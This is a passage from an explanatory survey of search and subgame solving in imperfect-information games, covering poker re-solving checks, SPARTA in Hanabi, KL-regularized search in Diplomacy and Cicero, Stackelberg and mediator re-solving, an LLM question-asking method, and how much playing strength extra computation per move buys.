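The program computes this bound after solving the subgame and keeps the blueprint if the bound is too high. Li and Huang tested this check in three-player versions of Leduc hold'em and Kuhn poker, a tiny game with one card per player. Without the check, re-solving with the standard gadget widened the gap noticeably in 2% of cases in Leduc and 29% in Kuhn. The check caught every harmful case, but in Leduc it accepted only 86% of the new strategies, so about 12% were rejected even though they would have done no harm.

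In a six-player game far smaller than hold'em, the check took 27 seconds and the re-solving took 170 minutes. The check also needs each opponent's best reply inside the subgame, which a program like Pluribus cannot compute exactly in the early rounds. The gap covers only one player deviating at a time. In the heads-or-tails game, for example, choosing at random has a gap of zero but still loses to two players with the same habit.

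### Partners who share a strategy

In Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, a blueprint is something the partners can agree on. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, built a search called SPARTA on this basis. In its simplest form only one player searches:

1. The searcher works out the probability of each hand it may hold from the partners' actions. These beliefs are accurate because the partners really do follow the blueprint.
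2. For each legal action, it simulates many games in which everyone follows the blueprint afterwards.
3. It takes the action with the highest average score.

The searcher can always choose the blueprint's own action, so the action it picks is at least as good as that one on average. The same holds at each later turn, so search never lowers the expected score. This argument fails in poker because an opponent who knows about the search can change strategy to exploit it, whereas a Hanabi partner has no reason to.

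The only loss comes from sampling error. Lerer and colleagues prove that the expected score falls by at most

$$\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt N},$$

where T is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per move. The bound is very loose. With a range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 10 points for every move of the game. In practice the program also leaves the blueprint only if the estimated gain exceeds 0.05 points.

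If two players search independently, each has wrong beliefs about the other, and they score poorly. In the version where several players search, each one therefore repeats the others' searches exactly, using the same random numbers, for every hand they might have held. Early in the game that can mean almost 10 million hands, so the players put off this work until later hints have ruled out most of them. When too many hands still remain, the players follow the blueprint.

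| Blueprint | Players | No search | One player searches | Several players search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 2 | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD (trained by self-play) | 2 | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |
| SAD | 3 | 23.99 | 24.61 | – |
| SAD | 4 | 23.81 | 24.49 | – |
| SAD | 5 | 23.01 | 23.91 | – |

The maximum score is 25. The share of SAD's two-player games that ended in a perfect score rose from 56% to 75.5%. With three or more players, hand-written programs that pack extra information into each hint do even better. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists one that scores between 24.83 and 24.96 with SPARTA added.

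Search that is guaranteed not to do worse than the blueprint can still miss the best strategy. Suppose two partners score 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and their blueprint is for both to choose A. A player searching alone never switches to B, because B scores only if the partner switches too. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that SPARTA fails in some small games. Searching over joint plans would help, but with about 20 actions each, looking one move ahead for both players means comparing about 20^20 plans. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) avoids listing them by training a network further during play. This made little difference in ordinary Hanabi, where the blueprint was already very strong, but it clearly beat SPARTA in a harder version with fewer hints.

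### Diplomacy and human habits

SPARTA assumes that the partners' strategy is known exactly. This assumption fails with human partners, who may also be rivals. The best-known test of this setting is Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, writing their moves in secret and revealing them all at once. Players need allies to make progress, but allies can betray each other.

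As in the heads-or-tails game, a program can play an equilibrium and still lose because the other players are used to a different one. Diplomacy researchers therefore began with blueprints that imitate human games. In 2021, Jonathan Gray and colleagues at Facebook added a search one move ahead, and their program ranked in the top 2% of players on a website for a version of the game without negotiation.

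Plain search can still drift away from what people do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) limits this with a penalty for leaving the imitation strategy. If τ(a) is the probability that a human plays move a, Q(a) is the move's estimated value and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people betray an ally 10% of the time, and the search values betrayal at 0.6 and loyalty at 0.5. The program betrays 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and almost always with λ = 0.01. The same idea works in Hanabi, where *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that SPARTA with the penalty predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation network and scored far better when playing with copies of itself.

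Meta's 2022 program Cicero applied this kind of search to full Diplomacy with negotiation. It used the conversation to predict what each player would do, refined those predictions with the penalized search, then chose its own plan and wrote messages to match. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No safety theorem covers this kind of play. Staying close to human behaviour makes the program's predictions about other players more reliable, but it does not limit how much they could gain by exploiting it.

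### Commitments and mediators

Safe solving carries over to some games in which the players' interests only partly conflict. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then gives the best reply. Security planners use this model because poachers or attackers can observe a patrol's schedule.

Ling and Brown (2021), in *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, show how ordinary search can backfire here. Chance sends the follower left or right with equal probability, and in each case the follower may exit or stay:

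| | Exit | Stay, blueprint | Stay, after naive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (leader, follower) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Right (leader, follower) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Under the blueprint, the follower stays on the left and exits on the right, so the leader averages 1.5. Search raises the leader's payoff by one point in each subgame, but the follower now exits on the left and stays on the right, so the leader averages 0.5.

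The leader can avoid this by keeping the follower's choices the same as under the blueprint. On the left the follower must still get at least 0, and on the right at most 2. In poker, a safe program only has to cap what the opponent can win, but a leader may also have to guarantee the follower a minimum so that it still chooses to enter a subgame. Ling and Brown prove that with such limits the leader never does worse than with the blueprint. As with gifts, the subgames have to share the available slack.

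They tested the method by re-solving every subgame and computing the follower's best reply to the combined strategy. In five-card Goofspiel, the leader's payoff rose from 5.03 to 5.29 with 100 seconds per subgame. Solving the whole game took about 18,000 seconds to improve on the blueprint, but then reached 5.65. In the largest version of Leduc hold'em with a house fee, the solver could not set up the whole game, but search reduced the leader's average loss from 0.167 to 0.161. Loosening the limits helped at first, but in Leduc it eventually made the result worse than the blueprint. The method also requires the follower's best reply to the blueprint over the entire game, which rules out very large games.

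A mediator can solve the problem of choosing between equilibria. In the heads-or-tails game, it could flip a coin and privately tell all three players the same side. Nobody would gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. In *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Ling and Fang (2022) let the mediator follow a blueprint for its recommendations and refine it once play reaches a subgame. Their results cover two-player games without chance events. Refining only the subgame reached saves computation, which matters because a full plan has to cover pairs of action sequences, one from each player. For Battleship on a 3×2 board, that takes more than 10^8 numbers. Ling and Fang prove that each pair belongs to exactly one subgame or to the part of the game before the subgames, so the mediator can refine one subgame without affecting another. Their method is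 safe, meaning the refined plan never gives the players more reason to disobey than the blueprint did.

### A language model's questions

In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) use subgame solving to help a language model ask better questions in tasks like Twenty Questions. They treat the unknown answer as the choice of an opponent who wants the questioning to last as long as possible. This makes the task a two-player zero-sum game, even when there is no real opponent.

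Randomness helps in such a game. Suppose there are three possible items, and each of three questions singles out a different one. If the first question is fixed, the opponent can pick an item that always takes two questions, but if it is chosen at random, every item takes 5/3 questions on average.

At each turn the program works as follows:

1. A language model proposes three questions and works out which of the remaining items would get a "yes". The program repeats this for three questions ahead.
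2. Where the lookahead stops with n items left, the program estimates that log₂ n more questions are needed.
3. In the solver's game, the opponent first chooses again among all the items still possible, as in the Maxmargin gadget.
4. CFR solves this game, and the program draws its next question from the solution.

Maxmargin normally subtracts the old value of each of the opponent's hands, but here the estimate is the same for every remaining item, so the subtraction would change nothing. Cui and colleagues prove that the method is safe with respect to such estimates. This guarantee is limited because the estimate, log₂ n, assumes that every question splits the items evenly. For 100 diseases the estimate is about 7 questions, but in one test the method needed about 12 for the hardest disease.

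With GPT-4.1, an older model, the average number of questions for the hardest item was:

| Method | 100 diseases | 59 car faults | 136 common items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thought | 12.2 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Earlier lookahead method, which assumes equally likely items | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Asking the model directly | 16.8 | 12.7 | 13.8 |

The gain over the earlier lookahead method was about one question. It was larger when delays were penalized more heavily for serious conditions, with the worst weighted cost for diseases falling from 110 to 78. Average performance on diseases was about the same for the two methods. In the tests, a language model answered the questions in place of patients and mechanics, and the method assumes that its answers are never wrong.

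### Claims about business and defence

Sandholm founded two companies that hold exclusive licences to his laboratory's game-solving technology. According to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, Strategic Machine applies it to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defence and intelligence. The poker code that the university wrote with Facebook for Pluribus cannot be used for defence. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* says only that the companies "might incorporate" the multiplayer program into their services. These reports establish the licences and intended markets, but do not show that subgame solving improved any military or business decision.

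Ling and Brown mention two security problems where Stackelberg strategies have been used, airport patrols and protection against poachers. But the methods available before their paper computed those strategies entirely in advance, so these uses are not examples of subgame solving.

The best-documented commercial use is in poker training, where GTO Wizard's program solves during play and is open to outside testing.

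## How much playing strength does computation during play buy?

Libratus solved its poker subgames on a supercomputer, and Obscuro beat the top-rated Fog of War chess player while running on a desktop computer. Programs also differ greatly in how much of their computing they do before a game and how much during it.

### What each program spent

Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* reports that their program used about 25 million core hours in total, including 13 million for experiments and evaluation. The blueprint took 6 million, nested subgame solving 3 million and the overnight self-improver another 3 million. If all the subgame solving happened during the 120,000-hand match, it averaged 25 core hours a hand, or a minute or two on the 50 supercomputer nodes that each game used.

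| Program | Before play | During play |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | over 1 million core hours for training examples | one graphics card, under 5 seconds a move |
| Libratus (2017) | 6 million core hours for the blueprint | 50 supercomputer nodes per game |
| Pluribus (2019) | 8 days on one server, about $144 | search from the flop on |
| DeepNash (2022) | $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices | one network, no full search |
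| Obscuro (2024) | no blueprint, but a ready-made chess evaluation | six-core desktop computer |
| Ataraxos (2025) | less than $8,000 | one graphics card, 1.26 seconds a move |
| Generals.io agent (2026) | 672 graphics-card hours | laptop processor, 0.03 seconds a turn |

The training figures cover only the final run, so they understate what development required. The Generals.io agent's 672 hours, for example, are less than a fifth of the roughly 3,550 that Straka and colleagues list for all the training runs in their paper. Obscuro's entry leaves out the work other people put into Stockfish, the chess program that supplies its evaluation.

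Pluribus's blueprint took much less computation to produce than Libratus's, even though Pluribus played against five opponents instead of one, because Pluribus needed its blueprint mainly for the first betting round.

Computing during play also adds up over many games. Training games of Ataraxos averaged about 1,280 moves, based on totals in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Searching on half of those moves would keep one graphics card busy for about 13 minutes. After about 14,000 games of that length, the searches would have used as much computing as the training.

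### Doubling the time per move

Zhang and Sandholm measured what extra time is worth by playing Obscuro against itself. In each match, one copy had twice as long per move as the other, and they played 10,000 games. The scores convert to Elo, the rating scale used in chess. If a player scores a fraction s of the points, with a draw counting as half a win, its lead in Elo points is

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

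A score of 50% gives an Elo lead of 0, and Obscuro's 80% score against the top-rated human gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 241 points.

| Seconds per move | Score of the slower copy | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
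| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |

In total, Obscuro gained about 240 points from 256 times as much time per move. More than half of that came from the first three doublings, from a sixteenth of a second to half a second. Each gain has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the last three are clearly above zero but indistinguishable from one another. If each further doubling also added 16 points, Obscuro would need well over an hour per move to gain as much again as it did from the first three doublings.

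Both copies of Obscuro use the same algorithm and evaluation, so they differ only in thinking time and have the same weaknesses. The tests do not show how much the extra time would help against a human opponent, or whether it makes Obscuro harder to exploit.

Ataraxos shows a similar pattern in Stratego. It gained 74 Elo points from a quarter of a second of search and 123 from 1.26 seconds, though the margins of error for the searching versions overlap.

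### How large a blueprint would match search?

Designers can also strengthen a program by computing a larger blueprint. Noam Brown, who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, has often compared this approach with computation during play. The exploitability tests that he and Sandholm published in 2017 allow a rough calculation.

In the larger of two test games that end after the flop betting, a blueprint with 200 card buckets was exploitable for 283.7 mbb/h, and one with 30,000 buckets for 41.4. Subgame solving reduced the 200-bucket blueprint's exploitability to 49.3. If exploitability falls as a power law in the number of buckets between the two blueprints, a blueprint would need about 19,000 buckets to match that without solving, nearly 100 times as many.

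Solving also lowered the figure for the 30,000-bucket version, from 41.4 to 9.8. On the same trend, a blueprint alone would need about 1.3 million buckets to match that, some 40 times as many. The flop has only 1,286,792 distinct situations for each betting sequence, so such a blueprint would hardly group any hands. A trend drawn through two points is crude, but it shows that the ratio depends on the quality of the blueprint the solver starts from.

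Slides for a lecture by Brown (Stanford, 2026) include a chart of scaling in "a medium-sized poker game" and credit it to the same 2017 paper, so his estimates probably rest on this kind of comparison. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast interview with Brown, equates one unit of computation at answer time with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in model size. The notes present this as well understood and do not derive it. In the flop game above, the ratio could not exceed about 6,400 even for the 200-bucket blueprint, because a blueprint that much larger would already distinguish every hand. Nobody can compute exact exploitability in full no-limit hold'em, so a ratio for that game would have to come from match results or extrapolation.

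### From poker to language models

The rules of the annual poker competition allowed two processor cores and a few seconds per hand during play but set no limit on computing beforehand. Researchers therefore had little reason to work on search, and teams concentrated on larger blueprints.

Brown saw the same imbalance in language models. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, while he was a researcher at Meta's FAIR laboratory, he described a big emphasis on scaling up training, "but the inference cost is still fixed". Inference is the computation a trained model does to produce an answer. He later worked on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Stanford slides group poker and Go with such reasoning models as cases where computation at decision time brought large gains. Liu adds in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's lecture, that a single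 benchmark score doesn't show how much computation went into each answer.

The poker ratios do not transfer to language models. A poker program solves a defined game against an opponent and can check its result against an equilibrium, but a reasoning model usually has no opponent and no exact solution to converge to. Researchers therefore have to measure its gain from extra time separately on each kind of task.

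### Strong play without search

DeepNash, which plays using a neural network and almost no search, reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time Stratego rankings of Gravon, an online game site. Sokota and colleagues point out that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes a filter in DeepNash that looks two moves ahead, although its developers call DeepNash a method without search. The filter estimates the best that a move could achieve, assuming the most favourable hidden pieces for any attack. If even that is clearly worse than the current position, DeepNash drops the move. The filter affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon. DeepNash also drops every move that its network gives a probability below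 3%.

These precautions matter because Stratego games are long. A network that makes a game-losing mistake on one move in 1,000 would make at least one such mistake in about 63% of games in which it plays 1,000 moves, and a patient opponent could wait for it. The two-move filter did not noticeably improve DeepNash's results against a copy without the filter, but it seemed to prevent some mistakes in games against people.

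The Generals.io agent is a stronger case. In this game, two players move simultaneously every half second, spreading armies across a grid and trying to capture each other's general. Each sees only their own cells and the cells around them. Straka and colleagues ran one fixed network on the public ranking ladder for two months from April 2026. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games.

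In games up to 20 September 2026, the agent beat the two highest-rated humans 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. Those scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. The second lead is much less certain, since the 95% lower bound on the agent's chance of winning a game against that player is only 51%. The agent also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, an older program that works through about thirty hand-written plans each turn.

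The agent needs about 32 milliseconds on a laptop for each half-second turn, so it leaves most of the time unused. Straka and colleagues do not report a version that searches in the remaining time. People have the same half second, so part of the agent's margin may come from its speed rather than its strategy.

Some programs that use search are also strong without it. In Barrage Stratego, the version with fewer pieces, Ataraxos's network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two, the network alone beat PerfectDou, previously the best program, by an average of 0.152 points a deal. Adding search raised the margin to 0.199, so the network accounted for about three-quarters of it.

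### When search pays

Search helps most where a single sequence of moves decides the game. In Fog of War chess, a player often knows enough about the enemy's position to calculate a win several moves ahead, and one oversight can lose the king. Search can find such a win during play, which a network alone would have to recognize from its training. Searching deeper helps less in Stratego. With 1,000 playouts, looking 40 moves ahead instead of 10 raised Ataraxos's rating by 29 points, which is within the margin of error, and took almost three times as long.

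When the blueprint is already strong, computation during play can improve it only a little, and the errors of an unfinished solution can outweigh that improvement. This probably happened in some of Kubicek and colleagues' tests of training during play.

A program therefore has to reserve enough time to converge as well as to look ahead. Obscuro runs two threads that add positions to its tree and one that computes the equilibrium. When its time is nearly up, it stops adding positions but keeps computing the equilibrium on the tree it has.

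Ataraxos cannot use extra time in this way, because its search stops after a single update. Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving, which Obscuro uses, might let Ataraxos keep improving its strategy for as long as it has time.
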